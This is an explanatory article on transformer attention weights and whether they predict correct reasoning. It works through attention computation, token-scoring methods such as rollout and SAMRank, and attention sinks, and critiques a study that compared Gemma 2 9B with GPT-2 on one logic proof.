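# Attention Scores as a Signal of Correct Reasoning in Language Models

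## What are attention weights, and what could they predict about reasoning?

Attention weights are numbers computed whenever a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of information that one position in the text draws from another. Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can extract the weights and print them as a coloured table, which makes it tempting to use them to explain what happens inside the model. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) printed such pictures in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, and remarked that many of the patterns seemed related to sentence structure.

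*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) reported that models which reason correctly give more attention to the word that should come next, and to words of the right part of speech. If this held in general, attention weights might help detect bad reasoning before anyone had checked the answer. How much evidence it would take to establish that depends on exactly what is being claimed, and understanding the claim requires knowing how the weights are computed.

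### How a transformer computes attention

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, while an invented word such as "sterpus" may take several. The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

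A language model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, a feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately and an attention part that combines vectors from different positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, point out that only attention combines vectors this way. So if a model writes "transparent" because that word appeared earlier in the prompt, attention must have carried the information forward in some layer.

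The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices that it acquired in training, and so obtains three new vectors per position. The query represents the position in its role as reader. The key represents it as something that other positions may read, and the value is the content that it passes on if they do. Vaswani and colleagues combined the three in one formula:

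Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q is a matrix with one row for each position, holding that position's query. K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The superscript T means that K's rows and columns are swapped, so QKᵀ is a square table containing the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, and a large one means that the query and key match well. The number of entries in a query or key vector is d, which is 64 in the original model. In each row of the table, the softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each entry and divides the results by their total, so that the row consists of positive shares that sum to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each position an average of the values, weighted by the shares in its row.

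An entry in the table is called an attention logit before the softmax and an attention weight after it. Papers use "attention score" for either. A head's attention map is its full table of weights, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position attended to.

Dividing by √d affects how concentrated attention is. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when the products are large, training hardly makes progress, because one position gets nearly all the weight and small changes to the products have almost no effect. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

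A model has many such maps. Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models whose maps Hsiao and Dutta compared, has 42 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 672 maps for every text. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, note that a prompt of only 100 tokens yields millions of weights in Meta's LLaMA model. They therefore kept only the last token's row in each map, because the model computes its next prediction from the vector at that position. In their experiments, this gave similar results to using the full maps. It is still a simplification, because information can reach the last position through positions in between.

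### What the causal mask rules out

As it stands, the formula compares every position with every other, including those that come later. During training the whole text is present at once, and a model that could draw on later positions would learn to copy the next token instead of predicting it. Designers prevent this with a causal mask. They set to minus infinity every logit for which the position read comes after the reading position, and the softmax turns each of these into a weight of exactly 0. The first row of any causal attention map is therefore trivial: the first token can draw only on itself, with weight 1. (Models of the BERT type work without this restriction. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, they learn to guess a hidden word from the words on both sides.)

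Under the mask, a model cannot attend to a token it has yet to choose, because that token has no position and therefore no key and no column in the map. The idea that good reasoners attend to the upcoming correct token must therefore refer to the correct next word in context. This means an earlier occurrence of the same word, in the prompt or in what the model has written so far.

This weight exists only when the answer word already appears earlier in the text. The conclusion of a logic puzzle usually reuses words from the premises, but when a model has just written "17 + 25 =", there may be no earlier "42" whose weight can be measured, even if the arithmetic is correct. If the word appears several times, each occurrence has its own weight, and an analyst must decide whether to add them up or pick one.

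### The Wren prompt, worked through

One of Hsiao and Dutta's test questions is "Sterpuses are transparent. Wren is a sterpus. Prove: Wren is transparent". The expected proof is "Wren is a sterpus. Sterpuses are transparent. Wren is transparent." Suppose a model has written the first two sentences of this proof and the words "Wren is", and must now continue. The word "transparent" has already occurred three times, twice in the question and once in the model's second sentence.

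To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a single head and only one earlier occurrence each of "transparent", "sterpus" and "Wren", with each word treated as one token. Their logits in the row for "is" are 2, 1 and 0. The value vectors below are also invented and have two entries each, where a real head might have 64.

| Earlier token | Logit | e to that power | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
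|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transparent | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| sterpus | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| Wren | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.76, 0.33) |

Each weight is an entry in the third column divided by the column's total. For "transparent", this is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.76, 0.33), a mixture dominated by the value of "transparent". Another matrix converts this output to the length of the model's main vectors, and the layer adds the result to the vector at "is". Later layers process that vector further, and the model turns it into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer, so the weight of 0.67 does not mean a 67% chance that the model writes "transparent".

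With d = 64, the scaling divides each dot product by 8, so the dot products behind these logits were 16, 8 and 0. Without the scaling, "transparent" would have received more than 0.999 of the attention.

Attention weights are relative, so if the logit for "Wren" rose from 0 to 2, the weight on "transparent" would drop from 0.67 to 0.42 even though nothing about "transparent" had changed. The weights also don't show what information a head takes from a token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as moving information between positions, and stresses that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what it takes. If the value of "transparent" had been (0, 0), the token would have contributed nothing to the output despite its weight of 0.67.

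### Reasoning traces and what counts as correct

The three-sentence proof is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before or on the way to its answer. Users once had to elicit such traces by putting worked examples in the prompt, as Hsiao and Dutta did with three examples before the Wren question. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers now train models to produce them by default. The model generates each token from the text so far, so later positions can attend to the model's own earlier steps.

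One can judge a trace by its next tokens, its steps or its final answer, and these judgments may disagree. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, ended its proof on the Wren question with "Wren is a sterpus". The expected proof has "transparent" after "Wren is" at that point, so GPT-2's next token, "a", was wrong. But "a" is the right token after the same words in the proof's first sentence. A next token is right or wrong only relative to a place in some reference text, and a differently worded proof may be just as good.

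"Wren is a sterpus" is harder to fault as a step. It is true and follows from the premises, since it is one of them, but the proof never reaches its conclusion. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of step-by-step solutions for testing whether models can find mistakes, counts a step as erroneous if it contains, among other things, a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or the omission of a necessary condition or justification. Models taking the test must locate only the earliest error, because the steps after it are hard to classify. A deduction from a false premise can be valid even though the solution already contains an error. An attention study that labels every step as right or wrong has to decide how to label such steps.

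Final answers are the easiest part of a solution to check, but they reveal the least about the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses "miracle steps" to mean invalid steps after which the correct answer suddenly appears. In one case, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line gave x = 73, which was correct. The paper also describes correct answers reached by coincidence, such as when a problem asks only for the sum of two numbers and a wrong pair has the right sum.

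A trace can contain a reasoning error and still give a sound argument for the correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that had a correct final answer and at least one reasoning error. The argument for the answer failed in only two of them. Of the other errors, eight occurred in exploratory branches or were repaired before the model concluded, seven concerned supplementary claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the requested conclusion. The sample is small, and graders' verdicts depend most on the marking scheme when the errors were repaired. Still, the traces with a correct answer, those with no wrong step, and those with a sound argument are different sets, so an attention score that identifies one set may not identify the others.

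### Three claims about attention and correctness

The most modest claim is that attention differs between right and wrong answers. To support it, a researcher needs many answers of both kinds from the same model, on comparable questions, and a measure chosen before looking at the results. Comparing a strong model with a weak one is not enough, since they also differ in size and training data. Prompt length can distort comparisons even within one model. Attention weights sum to 1, so a longer prompt spreads them over more positions. If the harder questions are also longer, wrong answers will tend to have a lower average weight per position simply because their prompts are longer.

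To show that attention predicts correctness, a researcher must choose the score, including the head and layer, on one set of questions and test it on another. With 672 heads to choose from, at least one will separate right answers from wrong ones by luck in almost any small sample. The score should also beat signals that are easier to compute, such as the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

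The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose the weight on the correct next word was 0.67, 0.50 and 0.20 in three correct answers, and 0.30 and 0.10 in two incorrect ones. Of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher weight in five, all except 0.20 against 0.30, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the score tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

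Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not increase when a method simply predicts the more common outcome every time. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a method that labels every answer correct has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. However, the AUROC can change sharply in small samples. In the example, it would have been a perfect 1 if the incorrect answer that scored 0.30 had scored 0.15.

The claim that attention explains the output is a causal one, and successful prediction can't establish it. With the long prompts, for example, thin attention could predict errors on new questions quite well without causing any of them. A head could also be necessary for the right answer but predict nothing, because it gives "transparent" the same large weight whether the model is right or wrong. Testing for a cause requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes a weight or disables a head and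 observes whether the output changes. Hou and colleagues removed heads that their analysis of attention had singled out, and accuracy fell significantly. Such a result needs a comparison with the removal of other heads, because damage almost anywhere may hurt a model. Removing a head also removes both its weights and its values, and researchers dispute how far the weights alone can explain what a model writes.

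## How is an attention map turned into a score for a token?

A token-level score gives each token one number, but even a short prompt yields millions of attention weights. Reporting how much attention a word received therefore means selecting or combining a small part of these weights, and two sensible ways of doing so can rank the same words in opposite orders.

In the formulas below, A[i, j] is the weight that position i gives to position j in one head's map. T is the number of tokens, and the model predicts the next token at position T.

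### One row of one head

The simplest score is a single entry from the row of the predicting position:

score(j) = A[T, j]

In the Wren example, the score was 0.67 for "transparent" in the row for "is". This score is useful to a researcher who already knows which head to examine.

It is easy to read the wrong row, because the weights that help to produce "transparent" are in the row for "is", the word before it. The row for "transparent" itself helps to predict the next word. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) used attention to match words in a German-to-English translation model, pairing each English word with the German word that had the largest weight. In the best layer, the error rate was 47.7% with the row that produced the English word and 29.8% with the next row, where the model had just received that word as input.

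In higher layers, the attention in a token's column may also have little to do with that token, because the vector at its position has by then absorbed information from other positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested this on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, given words such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They compared these changes with the attention weights, averaged over heads, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

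### Averages and maxima over heads

A researcher who has no reason to prefer one head can average over all H heads of a layer, or take the largest weight that any of them gives:

mean score(j) = (A₁[T, j] + … + A_H[T, j]) / H

max score(j) = the largest of A₁[T, j], …, A_H[T, j]

Suppose one of 16 heads gives "transparent" a weight of 0.80 and the other 15 give it 0.01 each. The mean is 0.06 and the maximum is 0.80. If a single head does the copying, its large weight barely shows in the mean but is kept in the maximum. However, the maximum could equally come from a head whose large weight has nothing to do with the task. Maxima also tend to grow with the number of heads, which makes them hard to compare between models.

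Heads in the same layer can have quite different functions. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that one head in the first layer of GPT-2 favours earlier copies of the current token, while another connects the pieces of split words, such as "iens" with "sap" in "sapiens". Averaging the attention of these two heads gives a score that doesn't describe what either one does.

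Layers raise the same problem as heads. Hou and colleagues averaged attention over heads but kept each layer's result. They then looked for the smallest set of layers that preserved LLaMA's accuracy on a separate set of questions and discarded the rest, which was 13 of the 32 layers for one task and 15 for another.

### Column sums and their position bias

All the scores so far use only the last row. To measure how much attention a token receives from the whole text, one can add up its column:

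score(j) = A[1, j] + A[2, j] + … + A[T, j]

Column sums are useful for finding the tokens on which a text as a whole draws. SAMRank, the score that Hsiao and Dutta used, builds on them. But they favour early tokens, as a head with no preferences at all shows. In this map of four tokens, each position spreads its attention evenly over everything it can access:

| Reading position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
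|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column sum | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The first token scores eight times as high as the last. With 100 tokens, the sums would be 5.19 for the first token, 0.71 for the fiftieth and 0.01 for the last. Since the premises of a puzzle come before the proof, the words in the premises would score higher than the model's own steps even in a head whose attention didn't depend on content.

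Dividing each sum by the number of positions that can attend to the token does not fully solve the problem. In the example, the scores become 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, so early tokens still score highest. This happens because the first few rows divide their attention among few tokens. A better correction divides each column sum by the sum that even attention would produce. Every token in the example then scores exactly 1, and a score above 1 means that a token receives more attention than it would if attention were even.

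### From tokens to sentences and steps

Reasoning consists of statements, so many studies need a score for a sentence or step. This can be the sum, mean or maximum of its token weights. Suppose a four-token premise has weights of 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, while a twelve-token premise has 0.04 on every token. The long premise has the higher sum (0.48 against 0.34), but the short one has the higher mean (0.085 against 0.04) and maximum (0.30 against 0.04). Sums tend to be higher for longer sentences, means can be low for a long sentence with one important word, and maxima depend on a single token.

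Hou and colleagues compute one score for each premise paired with the question. They say they average over the premise's tokens, because maxima cannot distinguish premises that share many words, and take the maximum over the question's tokens. However, their printed formula takes the maximum over both, so anyone reproducing the score needs the code as well as the description.

### Attention rollout

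Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, addresses the mixing of information in higher layers. It traces each layer's weights back to the original tokens. Attention is only part of what reaches a position, because each layer adds its output to the vector that is already there, through what is called a residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema represent this with the identity matrix I, in which each position gives itself a weight of 1 and all others 0. They average a layer's map over its heads, mix it half and half with I, and multiply the results for all L layers:

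Ā = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

R = Ā_L × … × Ā₂ × Ā₁

The score of token j is then the entry R[T, j]. For example, with three tokens and two layers of even attention, the third row of A is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Halving it and adding 0.5 at the token's own position gives (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The second row becomes (1/4, 3/4, 0), and the first stays (1, 0, 0).

Information from the first token can reach the third position by three routes. Layer 2 can take it from position 1, which contributes 1/6 × 1 = 0.167. Layer 2 can also take it from position 2, where layer 1 had already mixed some in, which contributes 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.042. Or layer 1 can bring it to position 3, where it stays through layer 2, which contributes 2/3 × 1/6 = 0.111. The total is 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.24 for the second token and 0.44 for the third. Without the identity term, the scores would be 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

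In Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, rollout from the top layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of replacing words, compared with 0.29 for that layer's raw weights. On a sentiment task with a different model, they compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input vector. There the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each token to the top. It did about as well as rollout on both tasks, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

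Such correlations are a weak reason to choose a score. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared rollout with several other methods of ranking words by importance and found an average correlation of only 0.17. The other methods hardly agreed with one another either. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods cannot show which one is right unless the true ranking is known.

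### Why rollout drifts towards the first token

Abnar and Zuidema tested models without a causal mask, and warned that rollout would favour the first tokens in models with one. This is because, as the shares are traced back from the top layer, part of each position's share moves to earlier positions at every layer and none moves to later ones. Whatever reaches the first position stays there, because the first token can attend only to itself. If the three-token example had ten layers instead of two, the scores would be 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

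Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens in any causal model made only of attention layers, provided that its matrices stay within certain bounds. With more layers, the first token's share approaches 1 and every later token's share shrinks exponentially. The proof relies on softmax never giving a weight of exactly 0 to a position that the mask allows, so some of the share always moves to earlier tokens. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this shift but doesn't stop it.

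Measurements on real models do not show this collapse. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the discrepancy to the residual connection. It replaces the fixed halves with a weight of λ for attention and 1 − λ for the identity, and estimates λ separately for each layer. In theory, rollout still collapses as layers are added if the sum of the λs grows without bound, as it does with a fixed half, but not if the sum stays finite. The value of λ also makes a large difference at ordinary depths. With λ = 0.1, the ten-layer example gives 0.30, 0.19 and 0.50, so the last token scores highest instead of the first.

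Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the resulting profiles with the measured influence of tokens at each position, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. They measured the discrepancy with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one profile would have to move, and how far, to match the other. The distance averaged 0.62 for attention alone and 0.09 for their method, which was also about 85% better than rollout with fixed halves. These results support the method for average effects of position, but they do not test whether the score picks out the right word in a particular prompt.

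Rollout is still used on causal models. Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used it in *Attend or Perish* to compute the share of attention that goes to the tokens a known algorithm needs. Their formula adds the full identity matrix to the attention matrix instead of averaging the two. This doubles every entry at each layer, so rescaling the rows to sum to 1 gives the same result, including the drift. As they acknowledge, rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers.

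### Weighting by the size of the value

A large weight on a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to a head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

score(j) = A[T, j] × ‖f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) = (xⱼ W_V + b_V) W_O

Here xⱼ is the attention input vector at position j. The matrix W_V and the constant b_V turn it into the value, and W_O converts the value to a vector with as many entries as the model's main vectors. The double bars denote the size of the result, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

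Kobayashi and colleagues applied the score to BERT, which places a special separator token at the end of each passage. Earlier work had found that this token receives very large weights. They found that its transformed vectors were small, and tended to be smaller where the weights were larger. The rank correlation between weight and vector size was −0.69 for the separator, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator therefore contributed far less to the output than one would expect from its weights. In the translation model, using the new score instead of the weights reduced the best layer's error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%.

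This score doesn't account for direction. Two large, opposite vectors both score highly, even though they cancel out. A vector's length also doesn't show whether it makes the correct next word more likely. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) instead computes how much each vector raises or lowers the output logit of a given next word, the number from which the model calculates that word's probability. It then uses a form of rollout to divide this effect among the original tokens. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 5 + 1 = 6.

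### Attention sinks

In most causal models, the first token receives a great deal of attention whatever it is. It is the most common attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In one model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average. Punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can be sinks too.

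The usual explanation is that the softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing when no earlier token is relevant. It can get nearly the same effect by giving most of its attention to a token with a small value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, and that its keys point in a direction that matches queries well.

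Experiments with modified models support this account. One modification adds 1 to the softmax's denominator, which has the same effect as adding a position with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zeros. According to Su and colleagues, this reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. Another modification multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can switch the head off. In the model where the first token had received 46.7% of the attention, gating reduced its share to 4.8%.

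Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that it is useful for a head to do almost nothing, because this keeps the vectors at different positions from mixing too much. Their argument is compatible with the softmax account, which explains why a head needs a sink to do nothing but not why doing nothing would help.

Recent work has also examined how a token becomes a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps at around layer 2, just as the token's main vector becomes much longer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the jump to the feed-forward part of an early layer, which adds enormous values to a few entries of the vector. Before the next attention step, the model rescales each vector to a standard length. Those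 few entries then dominate, so the vector is nearly the same in every text, and heads can learn queries that reliably match its key.

This is probably not the only way sinks form. Sun and colleagues suppressed the enormous values by changing how the model rescales its vectors, but the sinks remained. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components that create the sink in GPT-2 and found that other models have sinks despite lacking one or more of these components.

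### What removing a sink does to a score

We can see how a sink affects a score by adding a first token with a logit of 5 and a very small value vector to the Wren example. For simplicity, the value lengths here leave out the conversion by W_O.

| Token | Logit | Weight | Weight without the sink | Value length | Weight × value length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5 | 0.930 | – | 0.02 | 0.019 |
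| transparent | 2 | 0.046 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.046 |
| sterpus | 1 | 0.017 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.017 |
| Wren | 0 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.009 |

The sink lowers the weight on "transparent" from 0.67 to 0.046. Setting the sink's weight to 0 and dividing the other weights in the row by their sum restores the original values exactly. Multiplying each weight by the length of its token's value vector also puts "transparent" back in first place, and it doesn't require deciding which tokens are sinks.

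Excluding some tokens can change published scores substantially. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) studied how a translation model attends to the source sentence. When they removed punctuation, language tags and special tokens and rescaled the attention on the remaining tokens, a score for how evenly the model spreads its attention rose from 36.7% to 70.7%. The size of the correction is uncertain because the paper gives the share of attention on those remaining tokens as 9–17% in one place and 30–35% in another.

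Removing the sink also hides how much the head is copying from other tokens. If the sink's logit were 0 instead of 5, "transparent" would have a weight of 0.61, and the head would copy much more from it. After removal, the weight is 0.67 in both cases, so a nearly inactive head looks the same as an active one. If wrong answers arise because the head is inactive, the raw weight could reveal this but the corrected weight could not. The corrected weight is more useful for detecting errors that arise because the head attends to the wrong word. A careful study would report the sink's share alongside the corrected score.

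Whether it is safe to discard a sink also depends on what the sink does. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) distinguishes two views in the literature. In one, a sink is an empty position for heads with nothing to attend to. In the other, it is a place where the model stores information for later. The first token can't store anything from the rest of the prompt, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. But a comma or line break in the middle of a proof could hold a summary of the preceding step, and discarding it might remove the attention that matters.

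In models that use gates, a token's score should include the gate's value, because a head can give "transparent" a weight of 0.9 while its gate is almost closed. Su and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 as examples of gated models.

### Extracting and matching the weights

Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention process the map in blocks and keep only the final averages of the values, so they never store the full map. To obtain the weights, a researcher can switch to slower code that stores them, called "eager" attention in the Transformers library. This soon becomes impractical for long reasoning traces. At two bytes per entry, all 672 maps of Gemma 2 9B would take up about 86 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, while one row from each map would take up only about 11 megabytes. A researcher who needs just a few rows can save the queries and keys and recompute those rows, repeating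 every adjustment the model makes to the queries and keys, such as the rotation many models use to encode position.

Some layers have no attention map. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a design in which three of every four attention layers carry forward a fixed-size summary instead of comparing each position with all earlier ones. A score for that model can cover only the remaining quarter of its attention layers.

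Words that consist of several tokens need a further rule. If "sterpus" takes three tokens, the attention it receives is the sum of their three columns. The attention it gives can be measured by averaging their three rows, which keeps the total at 1, or by using only the last row. The last row is the right one for predicting the next word, because the model has processed the whole of "sterpus" only at that token. Column sums need care because a word's later tokens often attend to its earlier ones, which adds attention from the word itself to what it receives from the rest of the text.

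Adding up a repeated word's attention weights can rank it differently from picking one of them. If the three earlier occurrences of "transparent" have weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, their sum of 0.45 is higher than the weight of a word that occurs once with 0.30, but their maximum of 0.20 is lower. The sum measures the total attention a word gets, so it rises with repetition even in a head that attends evenly. A search for exact matches may also miss occurrences, since "Sterpuses" at the start of a sentence and "sterpus" later on can consist of entirely different tokens.

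## What did the study linking attention to correct next words measure?

Hsiao and Dutta mainly wanted to know how large a language model must be before it can reason. At the end of their study, they examined attention to explain why one model completed a proof and another did not. This comparison, between an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 on a single proof, is their only evidence that good reasoners attend to the correct next word.

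### The models and the logic task

The study covers 23 models from six families. The smallest is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest is Gemma 2 9B, with 9.2 billion. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-2 answered 4.18% of 1,221 questions correctly and Gemma 2 9B answered 75.92%. Accuracy was 19.57% for the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.54 billion parameters, and 43.00% for a Stable LM 2 model with 1.6 billion. Hsiao and Dutta concluded that reasoning improves sharply at around 1.6 billion parameters.

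They also tested the models on PrOntoQA-OOD, a program that generates logic puzzles. Saparov and He introduced the original version, PrOntoQA, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) because a model may answer ordinary questions from memory instead of reasoning. Their program creates a small hierarchy of concepts, often with invented names, and moves up it from a random starting point to obtain a proof. It then turns both into sentences with a very simple grammar, which lets a second program translate a model's sentences back into logic and check every step.

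The original puzzles need only one rule of deduction, while PrOntoQA-OOD, which Saparov and colleagues published in 2023, has six. Hsiao and Dutta gave each model 100 questions per rule and used the benchmark's script to compare the answers with the expected proofs.

| Rule | What it allows | Accuracy of selected models |
|---|---|---|
| Implication elimination | Applying a general statement to one case, as in the Wren question | SmolLM2-135M 68%, OpenELM-270M-Instruct 78% |
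| Conjunction introduction and elimination | Joining two statements with "and", or separating them | All models above 95% |
| Disjunction introduction | Going from "Alex is an impus" to "Alex is earthy or an impus" | All models above 95% |
| Disjunction elimination | Showing that a conclusion holds in both cases of an "or" | GPT-2 Large 0%, OpenELM-1.1B-Instruct 53% |
| Proof by contradiction | Rejecting an assumption that contradicts a premise | GPT-2 XL 0%, Stable LM 2 Zephyr 1.6B 22% |

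The Wren question belongs to the first row. SmolLM2-135M is about the same size as GPT-2 and solved 68 of its 100 questions of this kind. A model far below the supposed threshold can therefore usually solve them.

### One proof in two models

Hsiao and Dutta analyzed attention on only the Wren question, with its three worked examples. Gemma 2 9B wrote the expected proof, while GPT-2 ended with "Wren is a sterpus".

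The Wren question is easy even by the benchmark's standards. It has two premises, both used in the proof, and no distractor sentences, and "transparent" is the only property it mentions. Saparov and He added distractors to their puzzles so that a model could not guess the answer without reasoning. They found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two OpenAI models, were good at individual deductions but often chose the wrong step when several valid ones were available.

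The question also states the conclusion, "Prove: Wren is transparent". Before the last "Wren is", which the model has to continue, "Wren is a sterpus" appears twice, once in the question and once in the proof, and "Wren is transparent" appears once. A model could therefore produce either continuation by copying. GPT-2 may have repeated the more frequent one, and Gemma may have deduced the conclusion or copied the sentence it had to prove. Attention to "transparent" would be compatible with both explanations of Gemma's success.

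Both experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest output logit, and a repetition penalty of 0.0001, which made copying even more likely. In the Transformers library, this penalty divides the positive logits of tokens that have already occurred and multiplies their negative ones. Values above 1 discourage repetition, but 0.0001 strongly encourages it by turning a logit of 2 into 20,000 and a logit of −2 into −0.0002. Hsiao and Dutta chose the value to stop models from returning empty answers. In practice, a new word can be picked only if every word already in the text has a negative logit or one very close to 0. The setting can't explain why GPT-2 preferred "a" to "transparent", since both words had occurred and the penalty preserves their order. But it almost forced the models to reuse words from the text, so these experiments are an unusual way to study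 whether models tend to do so on their own.

### The token-level score, step by step

Hsiao and Dutta gave both models the same text, ending in "Wren is", and used the first attention head of the last layer to compute a score for every token. They took the score from SAMRank, a method Kang and Shin published in 2023 for finding a document's key phrases.

With A and T as before, the calculation starts with the column sum, which SAMRank calls the global attention score:

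G(j) = A[1, j] + … + A[T, j]

The next step sets the first token's G to 0, which removes the attention sink. The printed formula doesn't name a token, so taken literally it would erase every score. But the accompanying sentence refers to interactions "beyond the first token", so the step must apply only to the first token.

The second part is the proportional attention score, P. To obtain it, one multiplies each column of the map by its token's G, divides each column by its new total, and adds up the rows:

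B[i, j] = A[i, j] × G(j)

B′[i, j] = B[i, j] / (B[1, j] + … + B[T, j])

P(i) = B′[i, 1] + … + B′[i, T]

Finally, the two parts are added and rescaled so that the lowest score in the text becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

S(i) = G(i) + P(i)

S′(i) = (S(i) − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S)

Multiplying by G has no effect except in the first column. It multiplies every entry in a column by the same number, and the division that follows cancels it, leaving B′[i, j] = A[i, j] / G(j). In the first column, G is 0, so the division becomes 0 divided by 0, and the example below treats the result as 0.

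P(i) also differs from G(i) in that it depends on the attention that token i gives, whereas G(i) is the attention that token i receives. For each token that token i reads, the formula for P(i) takes the share of that token's incoming attention that comes from i, then adds up these shares. An invented map of four tokens shows how much this difference matters.

| Reading position | First token | transparent | Wren | is |
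|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| transparent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wren | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row belongs to "is", where the model predicts the next word. Apart from the first token, "transparent" gets by far the largest weight there. The scores nevertheless put "is" on top:

| Token | G | P | S | S′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
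| transparent | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Wren | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| is | 0.10 | 2.07 | 2.17 | 1.00 |

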